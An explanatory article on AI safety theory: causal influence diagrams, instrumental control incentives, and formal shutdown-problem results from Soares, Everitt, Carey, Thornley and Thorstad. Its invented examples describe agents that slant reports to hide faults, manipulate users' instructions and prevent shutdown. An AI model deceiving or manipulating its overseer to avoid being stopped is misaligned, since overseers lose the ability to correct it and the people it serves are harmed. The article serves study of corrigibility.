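# Causal influence diagrams and an AI agent's incentive to influence its overseer's decisions

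## Causal diagrams of an agent and its overseer

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent the agent's choices, the quantities the agent tries to increase, and the other variables in its environment. Arrows into a choice show what the agent observes before choosing, and all other arrows show causal influence. Decision analysts devised influence diagrams to help people choose well, and AI safety researchers have adapted them to work out, from the structure of a situation, which variables an AI agent could benefit from influencing.

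An agent may have an incentive to influence the decisions of its overseer, the person who can stop or correct it. The power to stop the agent is a safeguard against mistakes designers make when they specify its goal. But overseers decide based on what they know, and much of that may come from the agent. An agent that writes progress reports, answers questions about its plans or manages the system that carries the stop signal has already influenced the overseer's decision by the time the overseer makes it. If being stopped lowers the agent's score and its earlier actions can make a stop less likely, taking those actions can raise its score, even if the agent is not hostile and does not fear being turned off.

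### From the off switch to the diagram

The worry that an AI agent will resist its overseer predates the use of causal influence diagrams to study it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) described a chess-playing robot and predicted that, without special precautions in its design, it would resist being turned off. The resistance would follow from its goal of winning games, since it can't win when it is off, even if nobody had programmed it to resist. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteract them. The argument is too general for a designer to use it to check whether a particular system, with a particular objective and particular powers, has the drive.

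Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, replace the robot with a small formal model. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and they study a crude form of correction, a shutdown button. The agent acts, observes whether the programmers press the button, and then acts again. The ordinary part of its utility function applies if they don't press the button. The shutdown part applies if they do, and gives a fixed utility c if the agent shuts down.

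Suppose that the agent can manipulate the programmers, by deceiving them or by blocking their way to the button, at some cost to its ordinary task. Write p for the probability that the button stays unpressed if the agent does not manipulate, δ for the amount by which manipulation raises that probability, χ for the cost, and v for what a manipulating agent earns when the button stays unpressed. Manipulation then changes the agent's expected utility by

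δ(v − c) − pχ.

The agent gains v − c in the extra cases where nobody presses the button, and loses χ in the cases where nobody would have pressed it anyway. If c is low enough, the total is positive, and an agent that maximises expected utility will accept the loss of χ to stop the programmers from pressing the button. If c is too high, the incentive reverses and the agent does better by provoking a press. Soares and colleagues caution that an action that sacrifices some utility and lowers the chance of a press need not be manipulative. For example, an agent that takes extra trouble to make its subagents corrigible may reassure the programmers by doing so, but the formula is the same for that action as for a deception.

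Soares and colleagues reject subtracting a penalty for deception as a remedy, because the agent would still gain from changing the programmers' beliefs and so would have reason to search for ways of doing so that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They want a system in which that incentive never arises. A designer who shares this aim needs a way to tell whether a proposed system creates the incentive.

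A group centred on DeepMind used influence diagrams in this way. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) required every arrow to have a causal meaning and asked which variables an agent would gain from observing or controlling. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew a range of proposals for safe AI in the same notation so that readers could compare their assumptions. The definitions now in general use come from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), and later work continues to use them. For example, *MONA* (2025) applies a theorem from the 2021 paper to a method of training agents.

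The early papers use different terms. Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a summary for a general audience, that they renamed "observation incentives" to "value of information", "intervention incentives" to "value of control", and "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive".

### Nodes, links and policies

The fitness app that Everitt and colleagues used as their running example in 2019 shows all the parts of a diagram. The app recommends a daily calorie intake and aims to make its user as fit as possible. The best intake depends on how physically active the user is, but the app cannot measure activity and has only a step count from a tracker.

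The recommendation is a *decision node*, a variable whose value the agent chooses. Papers in this field draw it as a rectangle. The user's fitness is a *utility node*, a number the agent tries to maximize, drawn as an octagon or a diamond. Physical activity and the step count are *structure nodes*, variables that the agent doesn't choose and that aren't part of its objective. (The 2019 papers call them chance nodes.) Arrows run from physical activity to the step count, from physical activity to fitness, and from the recommendation to fitness. A fourth arrow, from the step count to the recommendation, is an *information link*. It is usually dotted and means that the app knows the step count when it chooses. Physical activity has no such link, so the app must choose without knowing it.

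Missing arrows matter as much as drawn ones. The diagram has no arrow from the recommendation to physical activity, so it assumes that advice about food does not change how much the user exercises. If heavier meals make people walk less, the diagram is wrong, and any conclusion about incentives drawn from it may be wrong too.

A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to turn observations into a decision. The app's policy might be to recommend 2,500 calories to anyone who walks more than 10,000 steps and 2,000 to everyone else. An optimal policy maximises expected utility, summed over the utility nodes if the diagram has several. The diagram does not specify the policy. Researchers fix everything else and then work out what an agent with an optimal policy would do.

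Describing a system as having utility in this way is partly a convenience. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues point out that a system may learn from rewards in training and then run with its parameters frozen, receiving no reward. They still give it a utility node, because treating it as an agent that pursues its training reward may predict its behavior well. They call this the intentional stance, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

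A diagram therefore shows the agent's decisions, its objectives, the causal relationships around it and the limits on what it can observe. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues argue that this information is often enough to infer important facts about incentives, with few assumptions about how the agent was built, and that doing so with less is often impossible. The arrows do not show how strong each influence is, so comparing the strength of two incentives also requires numbers.

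### Functions, interventions and counterfactuals

A *structural causal influence model* adds functions and probabilities to a causal influence diagram. Everitt and colleagues define it in the 2021 paper as a tuple ⟨G, E, F, P⟩, where G is the diagram. E is a set of exogenous variables, one for each node, which represent whatever the diagram does not otherwise include. F is a set of *structural functions*, one for every node except the decisions, and P is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another. Each structural function computes the value of its node from the nodes with arrows into it and from its exogenous variable. In the fitness app, the exogenous variable for the step count might be whether the user wore the tracker. The function would then return the number of steps the user took if they wore it, and zero otherwise.

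All the randomness in the model comes from the exogenous variables. Once their values and the agent's policy are fixed, the functions determine everything else. Adding a policy turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, so Pearl's definitions of cause and counterfactual apply without change.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value. The notation do(X = x) means that the constant x replaces the function for X and every other function stays the same. The standard example is Pearl's burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, which prompts a call from the security company. Someone who hears the alarm should think a burglary more likely. Someone who sets it off by hand, do(alarm = on), will get the call but will not make a burglary more likely. An intervention changes a variable's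 effects but not its causes, whereas an observation is evidence about both.

Everitt and colleagues write an intervention as a subscript, so U<sub>x</sub> is the value U would take under do(X = x). In a *nested counterfactual*, the subscript is itself a counterfactual. Their example is a system that shows posts to a user and counts clicks. A post affects clicks both directly and by shifting the user's opinions. Suppose the system shows a political post. How likely would the user be to click on it if they held the opinions that an apolitical post would have produced? This counterfactual is written U<sub>O<sub>d</sub></sub>, where O is the user's opinion and d is the apolitical post. No experiment on a single user could produce this combination, but the functions define it exactly. One computes the opinion under d, holds it fixed, and then computes the clicks with the political post still shown.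 The result isolates the part of the post's effect that comes through the user's opinions.

The comparison has to concern the same user in the same circumstances, so the 2021 paper uses functions where the first of the 2019 papers used conditional probabilities. Functions with fixed exogenous values determine whether a particular user who clicked would still have clicked with different opinions, while a conditional probability gives only the share of users who click. Everitt and colleagues use these functions in their formal definition. Roughly, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when, under every optimal policy, the agent's action changes its expected utility through that variable.

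### The layout of the shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, brought the shutdown button into this notation. They define a *shutdown problem* as a structural causal influence model with one agent, two decisions and a causal path

D1 → H → D2 → S → U.

D1 is what the agent does before the human overseer gives any instruction. H is the overseer's decision, with H = 0 for an instruction to shut down and H = 1 for permission to continue. D2 is the agent's response. S is 0 if the agent and any subagents it has created have actually shut down. U is the human's utility. Each arrow can represent a longer chain of causes, and a particular problem may have more variables and arrows.

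The diagram keeps the order of events that Soares and colleagues used, but separates things that the older model combined. Obeying and shutting down are different nodes because one can happen without the other. An agent that has set subagents to work at D1 may try to stop at D2 and fail. A person who unplugs a robot makes S = 0 whatever the robot decides. Carey and Everitt also give the human's utility its own node, so that one can calculate how much the agent's conduct harms the person it serves.

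H is a structure node, even though the human makes decisions, because the analysis concerns the agent's choice. It therefore needs only a function from what the human sees to what the human orders. The function can describe a careful overseer, a distracted one or one who believes everything the agent reports. In this respect the layout is more general than the off-switch game, an earlier model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which assumes that the human responds rationally or nearly so.

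A single instruction with two possible values is a narrow setting. Carey and Everitt defend it by noting that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it has shut down, and that a long interaction can be divided into problems of this form, where at each moment D2 is the current decision and D1 is everything the agent did before. The first reason applies only to shutdown, because an agent that accepts a new goal keeps running and may resist the next change.

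Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot. A variable L is 1 if the user values the conversation and 0 if not, with equal probability. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user. Without manipulation, the user tells it to continue if L is 1 and to stop if L is 0. Manipulation reverses the instruction. The chatbot then decides whether the conversation continues. The user gets +1 from a continued conversation that they value, −1 from one that they do not, and 0 if the chatbot stops. If the chatbot follows the instruction without manipulating the user, the user's expected utility is 1/2. If it manipulates the user and then follows the instruction, the expected utility is −1/2, because it stops for users who value the conversation and continues for those who do not. Obedience alone therefore does not ensure that the user benefits, so Carey and Everitt add conditions that they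 call vigilance and caution.

In the example that accompanies the model, training rewards the chatbot for the time people spend talking to it rather than for the user's utility. When the two differ, the diagram needs a separate node, R, for the agent's reward.

### An example with numbers

This example and its numbers are invented. An agent is about to run a task, and the run will be faulty with probability 0.4. Before anyone can know whether there is a fault, the agent chooses whether its report on the run will be frank or slanted. The overseer later reads the report, which is either "clear" or "worrying", and stops the run only if the report is "worrying". A frank report is "worrying" exactly when there is a fault. Slanted reporting hides three quarters of the faults, so the overseer reads "clear" in those cases too.

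The agent receives 10 if the run continues and 0 if it stops, and it loses 1 for slanting in either case. The human receives 10 if a good run continues, −20 if a faulty run continues, and 0 if the run stops.

In the diagram of this example, D1 is the agent's reporting style. Arrows lead from D1 and from the fault to the report, from the report to H, and from H to the agent's reward R. A separate arrow from D1 to R represents the reward the agent loses by slanting the report. The human's utility U depends on the fault and on whether the run continues. No information link enters D1, because the agent chooses its style without knowing about the fault. The overseer's order takes effect immediately, as when someone pulls a plug, so S always equals H and D2 has no effect.

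There are three kinds of run, and the agent's choice makes a large difference to only one of them.

| Kind of run | Probability | With frank reporting | With slanted reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.6 | continues: agent 10, human +10 | continues: agent 9, human +10 |
| Fault that a slant would hide | 0.3 | stops: agent 0, human 0 | continues: agent 9, human −20 |
| Fault that a slant would not hide | 0.1 | stops: agent 0, human 0 | stops: agent −1, human 0 |
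| Expected payoff | | agent 6, human 6 | agent 8, human 0 |

If the agent reports frankly, the run continues with probability 0.6, and the agent's expected payoff is 10 × 0.6 = 6. If it slants its reports, the run continues with probability 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and its expected payoff is 10 × 0.9 − 1 = 8, so the optimal policy is to slant. The human's expected payoff is 10 × 0.6 = 6 if the agent is frank and 10 × 0.6 − 20 × 0.3 = 0 if it slants.

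The agent's reward does not refer to faults, honesty or the overseer's beliefs. The agent earns more by slanting its report only because the report affects the instruction and the instruction affects the reward. Learning of the slant would not help the overseer much. One "clear" report in three would conceal a fault, so letting the run continue on such a report would be worth (2/3) × 10 − (1/3) × 20 = 0 on average. Stopping the run is also worth 0, so the slanted report has no value to the overseer.

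The same example shows how an intervention differs from an observation. When the agent reports honestly, the overseer stops every faulty run, so the human receives 10 from each run observed to continue. The intervention do(H = 1) lets every run continue regardless of the report, including the faulty ones, so the human's expected utility is 10 × 0.6 − 20 × 0.4 = −2.

A nested counterfactual separates the two ways in which slanting changes the agent's reward. In a run with a fault that a slanted report would hide, a frank agent gets 0 and a slanting agent gets 9. If the agent reported frankly but the overseer gave the instruction they would have given after a slanted report, the run would continue and the agent would get 10. Slanting therefore adds 10 to the reward through the overseer's decision and subtracts 1 through the other arrow.

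## When an agent gains by controlling the overseer's decision

In the reporting example, slanting adds 10 to the agent's reward through the overseer's decision in three runs out of ten, an average gain of 3 over all runs. The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the same kind of average.

### The definition

Everitt and colleagues state the definition for a model with one decision, D. Write pa<sup>D</sup> for the values the agent observes before choosing, and π* for an optimal policy. Given those observations, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if every optimal policy satisfies

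E<sub>π*</sub>[U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> | pa<sup>D</sup>] ≠ E<sub>π*</sub>[U | pa<sup>D</sup>]

for some alternative decision d. The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from its policy. The left-hand side is a nested counterfactual, in which the agent acts as its policy prescribes but X takes the value it would have had under d. If the two sides differ, some of the agent's utility depends on what its decision does to X.

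In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the same test by imagining two copies of the decision. One affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has the incentive if the first copy makes a difference to its utility. In their example, a man is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would gain from controlling the weather, so the weather has value of control for him, but he has no instrumental control incentive on it because his sprinkler does not affect it.

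The reporting agent observes nothing before it chooses, and its only optimal policy is to slant, which earns 8. Suppose it slanted but the overseer decided as they would have after a frank report. The run would continue with probability 0.6 and the agent would still lose 1 for slanting, so it would earn 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Since 5 differs from 8, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on H, and 3 units of its expected reward come from the effect of slanting on the overseer's decision.

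In statistics, this quantity is known as Pearl's *natural indirect effect*. It is the change in an outcome when the treatment stays the same but an intermediate variable takes the value it would have had under another treatment. In a causal influence diagram, the treatment is the agent's decision and the outcome is its utility. The rest of the treatment's influence is the direct effect, which in the example is the loss of 1 for slanting. The indirect effect of 3 and the direct effect of −1 sum to 2, the difference between the 8 the agent earns by slanting and the 6 it would earn by being frank. They sum to the total because the overseer's decision and the loss from slanting contribute separately to the reward. When the two routes interact, the effects need not sum to the total.

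### Reading the incentive from the graph

Calculating the incentive requires a full model, with functions and probabilities, but the diagram alone is often enough to rule it out. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. In the reporting example, H meets this criterion because it lies on a path from the agent's choice to its reward. The fault does not meet it because no arrow leads from the agent's choice to the fault.

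The first half of the proof, soundness, shows that no model can contain the incentive without such a path. If the path is missing, at least one of its two parts is missing. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision cannot change X, whatever values the exogenous variables take, so replacing X with X<sub>d</sub> leaves its value the same. If no directed path leads from X to a utility node, X may change, but the utility does not. In both cases the utility is the same in every possible circumstance, and so is its average. This half of the proof does not assume that the policy is optimal, so it also holds for an agent that follows a poor policy.

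The second half, completeness, means that every diagram with such a path fits at least one model in which the incentive exists. Everitt and colleagues build such a model by picking a path from the decision through X to a utility node, letting every variable on it take the value 0 or 1, and making each variable after the decision copy the one before it. They fix every other variable at 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which earns 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under the decision 0, the later variables would copy that 0 and the utility would be 0. The two sides of the definition differ, so the incentive exists. Sharpening the criterion would therefore require information that the graph does not contain.

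*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) extends the definition and the proof from single variables to sets of variables. The extension matters when an agent has more than one overseer. Suppose that a run continues if either of two overseers approves it, and that both would approve after a slanted report but neither would after a frank one. If the agent sends the slanted report, changing one overseer's decision back to what it would have been after a frank report doesn't stop the run, because the other overseer still approves. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on either decision alone, but it does have one on the pair, because changing both decisions back would stop the run. A designer who calculated the incentive for one overseer at a time would miss it.

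The criterion also depends on the arrows being causal, and data on outcomes may not be enough to tell whether they are. Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams of a situation in which X affects the utility. One includes the arrow from X to the utility and the other omits it. Both give the same joint distribution of outcomes for every policy, but only the first shows the correct incentive. The same problem arises when an overseer always does what a report recommends. A diagram with an arrow from the report to the reward that bypasses the overseer would predict every outcome correctly, but it would wrongly imply that the agent has no incentive to influence the overseer.

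### What the graph leaves open

A diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one model that fits it has the incentive, so a particular model with that diagram may not have it. In the reporting example, changing the payoffs while leaving every arrow in place can change whether the agent has the incentive. The fifth column of the table below shows what the agent would earn if it kept to its best policy but the overseer decided as they would have after the other style of report.

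| Agent's payoffs | Frank | Slanted | Best policy | Best policy with H from the other style | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if the run continues, 0 if it stops; slanting costs 1 | 6 | 8 | slant | 5 | 3 |
| 10 if it continues, 0 if it stops; slanting costs 4 | 6 | 5 | be frank | 9 | −3 |
| 10 whether it continues or stops; slanting costs 1 | 10 | 9 | be frank | 10 | 0 |
| 10 if it continues, 20 if it stops; slanting costs 1 | 14 | 10 | be frank | 11 | 3 |

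When the agent receives 10 whether or not the overseer stops it, the incentive disappears. The path is still in the diagram, because a structural function does not have to depend on every input, but the overseer's decision no longer affects the reward. Some designs for safe shutdown are meant to make the reward equal in both cases.

If slanting its report carries a penalty of 4, the agent reports frankly but still has an instrumental control incentive. It would gain 3 if the overseer gave the more lenient instructions that follow a slanted report, but the penalty outweighs that gain. A designer can therefore treat the incentive as a warning that the agent's behaviour would change if it could influence the overseer with a small enough penalty, but not as a prediction that the agent will manipulate anyone.

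The first and last rows both have a difference of 3, but the agent in the first row gains when runs continue, while the agent in the last gains when they stop and would exaggerate faults if it had the option. The definition covers both cases because it uses "not equal" rather than "greater than". Neither the definition nor the path shows whether the agent gains from shutdown.

The path also doesn't show how much flows through H. If slanting hid only one fault in a hundred, that amount would fall from 3 to 0.04 and the diagram would look the same. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strength of different incentives, and the working group's post leaves measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work.

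The incentive to influence the overseer's decision can also be desirable. Suppose the agent's reward is the human's own payoff, minus 1 if it slants its report. This adds an arrow to the diagram from the fault to the reward. The agent now reports frankly and earns 6. If it still reported frankly but the overseer decided as they would after a slanted report, it would earn 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 0. The agent therefore gains 6 through the overseer's decision, twice as much as in the original example, because it benefits when the overseer catches faults.

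Manipulation can also occur without an instrumental control incentive. In the earlier example, the chatbot's manipulation reverses each user's instruction. Suppose the chatbot always follows the instruction, receives 10 for every conversation that continues, and cannot tell in advance which users value the conversation. Half the users tell it to continue if it doesn't manipulate them, and the other half do if it does. Its expected reward is 5 either way, so it has no reason to manipulate users or to refrain. Because the definition compares averages, the chatbot has no instrumental control incentive on the instruction, even though manipulation would change every instruction and lower the average user's utility by one unit.

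### Agents that decide more than once

The theorem covers a single decision, but Carey and Everitt's shutdown problem has two: D1, made before the overseer's instruction, and D2, the response to it. The usual way to apply the theorem is to choose a rule for D2, treat D2 as an ordinary variable that follows it, and analyse D1 alone. The result then depends on the chosen rule.

Carey illustrates this with a combination lock. An agent sets two dials in turn, each to a number from 0 to 9, and earns 1 if both end at 9 and 0 otherwise. If it sets the first dial to 9, its reward depends on the second dial, so it has an instrumental control incentive on that dial. If it sets the first dial to 8, it will earn 0 whatever it does next, so it has no such incentive.

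Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of a multi-decision incentive. The incentive may have to be present under all policies the agent could follow at its other decisions, under all optimal policies, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy of any kind. Each version implies the next. The second dial has the incentive under every optimal policy but not under every policy, so it satisfies all the versions except the first. The graphical criterion can still be applied if all decisions but one are replaced with ordinary variables. If the diagram then has no path from the remaining decision through X to a utility node, none of the four versions can hold. If there is such a path, it shows only that the weakest version is possible.

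This means that an agent can lack a reason to manipulate its overseer because it intends to disobey a shutdown order, and that training it to obey may give it a reason. Suppose that the reporting agent could ignore an order to stop without penalty, and that its second decision, D2, depends only on the order. Its best plan would be to report frankly, ignore the order and collect 10 every time. With D2 fixed in this way, the order doesn't affect the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the order at D1. If the agent's rule at D2 is to obey, it again has an incentive of 3 to control the order.

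Everitt and colleagues also consider treating the agent's whole policy as one large decision. This works only if there is a single agent, and the analyst can no longer tell which decision an incentive belongs to. Holding the other policies fixed has a different drawback. The definition depends on a hypothetical change to the environment, and they see no general reason why the other policies should stay the same when the environment changes. To tell when the single-decision criterion is safe to use, they suggest checking that no other mechanism adapts to the change in question.

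The overseer in the reporting example fails this test if they are even slightly observant. The agent's incentive to slant its reports depends on the overseer not noticing. Once the overseer learned about the slanting, they would lose nothing on average by stopping every run. The agent would then earn −1 by slanting, compared with 6 for being frank with an overseer who trusts it.

Whether a system has an instrumental control incentive also depends on which part of it is treated as the agent. Carey uses an example from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano about Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the reward that each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is treated as an agent that pursues reward, it has an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its environment. The incentive disappears if the agent is only the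 part that picks the action and its utility is the estimate, because the future state is then a side effect. The machine is the same in both diagrams and may do the same harm. Everitt and colleagues make a similar observation about actor-critic systems, in which one component acts and another scores the actions. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, although it does not meet the single-decision definition.

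### Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button

An instrumental control incentive does not determine which way the agent will push the overseer's decision. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a result that gives the direction based on the agent's preferences, without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility.

Thornley places the agent in what he calls a shutdown-influencing state, where it can choose Leave, Prevent or Cause. If it chooses Leave, it expects humans to press the shutdown button with probability g. Prevent lowers that probability to f, and Cause raises it to h. If the humans press the button, the agent shuts down at once. Otherwise it carries on. The action affects only the chances of these two outcomes. P is the *lottery* the agent predicts if they press the button, and U is the lottery it predicts if they do not. (U here is no longer the utility node.)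 A lottery assigns probabilities to trajectories, which are full sequences of states and actions. Frank reporting resembles Leave with g = 0.4, and slanting resembles Prevent with f = 0.1, except that slanting has a downside, which this setting rules out.

The proof relies mainly on two of the theorem's six premises. The first, *Backward Induction*, is that the agent predicts what it will choose or undergo at the next step and values its present actions accordingly. It therefore treats Leave as the lottery gP + (1 − g)U and Prevent as the lottery fP + (1 − f)U. The second, *Better Chances*, is that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when it prefers a higher probability of the first at the expense of the second. An agent that prefers U to P must then prefer Prevent to Leave, because Prevent makes U more likely.

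A trajectory includes the agent's past actions, so the U that follows Prevent differs slightly from the U that follows Leave. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation* deals with this by requiring the agent to be indifferent between trajectories that differ only in which of the three actions it took. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries* requires that moving probability between two equally good parts of a lottery does not make the whole better or worse. *Transitivity* is the usual requirement that an agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z. *Option Set Independence* requires that the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other options are available.

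Thornley concludes from these premises that an agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the unpressed lottery and Cause if it prefers the pressed lottery. The theorem covers every agent except one with no preference between the two lotteries.

A second theorem suggests that such a lack of preference will be rare in useful agents. It keeps Transitivity and Option Set Independence and adds *Completeness*, the condition that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that prefers discovering more facts to discovering fewer. It compares six short trajectories with six long ones, and each set has one trajectory for each number of facts from 0 to 5. If the agent is indifferent between a short trajectory with 3 facts and a long one with 2, it must prefer that short trajectory to a long one with 1 and prefer a long one with 3 to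 that short trajectory. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long one, so it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs.

The reward of 10 in the table has the same problem. It removes the incentive only if a continued run is worth exactly 10 to the agent. If some runs were worth 11 and others 9, and the agent could tell which, it would try to prolong the runs worth 11 and cut short those worth 9.

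Thornley's third theorem concerns what an agent will give up to manipulate a shutdown decision. A useful agent must sometimes accept less now for more later. Suppose the fact-finder would rather find 4 facts today and 7 tomorrow than 5 on each day, and would rather find 5 on each day than find 5 today and then shut down. By Transitivity, it prefers finding 4 today and 7 tomorrow to finding 5 today and then shutting down. It is willing to give up a fact today as part of a plan that keeps it running tomorrow. Thornley takes this to suggest that patient agents will spend resources on avoiding a shutdown, or on causing one if they prefer it, and that more patient agents will spend more. The example doesn't prove this, because the plan the agent prefers combines staying on with finding 7 facts tomorrow instead of 5.

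Thornley considers which premise a designer could make an agent violate, and finds no easy choice. An agent without Backward Induction would not think one step ahead. Better Chances seems to be a minimum requirement for sensible choice under uncertainty. Dropping Transitivity or the condition on shifted lotteries may be feasible, but Thornley doubts that it would help. Designs that compensate an agent for shutdown violate Option Set Independence, and he thinks this approach shows some promise despite known faults. Training an agent to dislike tampering with the button would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, but Thornley objects that "button manipulation" is a complex concept and that engineers cannot yet predict AI systems well enough to be confident that the dislike is general and strong enough. He proposes giving up Completeness, the remaining premise.

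### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the first theorem but disputes what people infer from it. He argues against the claim that it is difficult to design a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, and that does not try to prevent such requests. This problem is narrower than Thornley's because it concerns only catastrophic cases and does not count an agent that causes its own shutdown as a failure.

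In Thornley's setting, nobody has yet asked the agent to do anything. Thorstad adds an earlier step at which a human may ask it to shut down, and argues that the request matters in two ways. First, if people urgently want the agent to stop, it should raise its estimate of the chance that carrying on will end badly, and it may come to prefer shutdown. The theorem still applies, but its other half now implies that the agent will help bring about the shutdown. Second, the request becomes part of every trajectory that follows. An agent that cares about human preferences will not be indifferent between defying a request and complying with it, even if the later events are identical, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

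Both points depend on what the agent values. The original reporting agent receives 10 for a continued run, faulty or not, so news of a fault gives it no reason to stop. The agent that receives the human's payoff would react as Thorstad expects. He recognises this dependence, and argues that anyone who infers from the theorem that safe shutdown is difficult would also have to defend the assumption that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall far short of that standard and still not cause a catastrophe after an explicit warning.

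The reply is persuasive for agents that receive a request, but weaker when the agent can prevent the request from being made. In Thorstad's enlarged setting, the human speaks before the agent decides how to handle the button, whereas in the shutdown problem the agent makes decision D1 before the human gives the instruction. A slanted report gives the overseer no cause for concern, so the overseer never makes the request that would have changed the agent's beliefs. Thorstad's statement of the problem includes agents preventing requests, but his argument about learning from a request does not cover this case. His argument from concern for human preferences could cover it, but only if the agent's concern includes keeping people informed.

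Thorstad also objects to what the remedy sacrifices. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have trained agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, which means giving up Completeness. The agents collect coins on a grid with a button that prolongs the game. Training rewards them for collecting as many coins as they can in whatever time they have, and for being equally likely to end up in a short or a long game. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, while one trained this way presses it about half the time, however many coins the longer game would bring.

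Thorstad calls the lost coins a safety tax, and argues that developers could accept it unnecessarily if they misdiagnose why agents resist shutdown. The loss is real, but it comes from removing the disposition that worries Thornley, a readiness to prolong a run whenever the agent gains by it. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how often a longer run would harm people and whether the agent would stop if they asked.

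## Control incentives compared with responses, side effects and intentions

The instrumental control incentive (from here on, the control incentive) concerns whether an agent gains by influencing a request to stop, not whether it would stop when asked. People who worry about AI agents also discuss what an agent would like to control, what it responds to, what side effects it causes and what it intends. Each of these has its own formal definition, and an agent can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

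### Value of control

A variable has *value of control* if the agent could earn more by setting it directly. Everitt and colleagues compare the best expected utility the agent can reach with the best it could reach if it also chose the structural function for X:

max<sub>π</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[U] < max<sub>π, g</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[U<sub>g</sub>].

Here g is the new function for X, and it may use only the inputs X already had. In the reporting example, the agent scores at most 8. If it could set H = 1 directly, every run would continue, so it would have no reason to take the penalty for slanting its report, and it would score 10. The value of control for the overseer's decision is therefore 2.

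A variable can have value of control even if the agent can't set it. For example, the diagram could include a node for the overseer's temperament, which is settled before the agent starts, with an arrow to H. A strict overseer stops the run after a "worrying" report, as in the example above, and a lenient one lets every run continue. An agent that could choose a lenient overseer would again earn 10, so temperament also has a value of control of 2. But the agent has no control incentive on temperament, because no arrow leads to it from the agent's report.

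In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) considered it a shortcoming that earlier work on incentives included outcomes an agent cannot bring about. By the earlier standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way of doing so. They defined the control incentive to exclude such cases.

In diagrams, a control incentive is value of control plus the ability to act on it, since any diagram that admits a control incentive on a variable also admits value of control for it. A particular model, however, can have a control incentive without value of control. Suppose that slanting hid every fault and carried no penalty. The agent would slant and earn 10, the maximum possible, so being able to set H directly would add nothing. It would still have a control incentive of 10 − 6 = 4. A designer who checked only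 for value of control would miss an agent that already had complete control of the overseer's decision.

The graphical criterion for value of control is a directed path from X to a utility node, not counting information links from *nonrequisite* observations. An observation is nonrequisite if, given the decision and the agent's other observations, it carries no further information about the utilities the decision can affect, so an optimal agent can ignore it. Suppose the reporting agent sees the date before it chooses a style, and the date affects nothing else. A path leads from the date through the agent's choice to the reward, but controlling the date has no value. Everitt and colleagues therefore look for the path in the *minimal reduction*, which is the diagram with the links from nonrequisite observations deleted.

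### Response incentives

A *response incentive* concerns the causes of the agent's decision rather than its effects. A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to X, meaning that in some circumstances an intervention on X would change the decision. The graphical criterion is a directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction.

The reporting agent observes nothing before it chooses its style, so no variable has a response incentive at that point. If it knew about the fault, it could report frankly on good runs, earning 10, and slant its report on faulty ones, earning 0.75 × 10 − 1 = 6.5. On average it would earn 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6.5 = 8.6, which is 0.6 more than it can earn without knowing. This gain is the *value of information*, which, like value of control, ignores what the agent is able to do. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a pilot would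 benefit from knowing the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair.

The overseer's order, H, can have a response incentive at the agent's second decision, D2. Suppose the order no longer takes effect by itself and the agent has to carry it out. If the agent still receives 10 for any run that continues, it will continue whatever the overseer orders. But suppose it also loses 15 whenever it continues against an order to stop. Then, leaving aside the penalty for slanting, it receives −5 for disobeying that order, 0 for stopping and 10 for continuing with permission. Every optimal policy now follows the order, so H has a response incentive.

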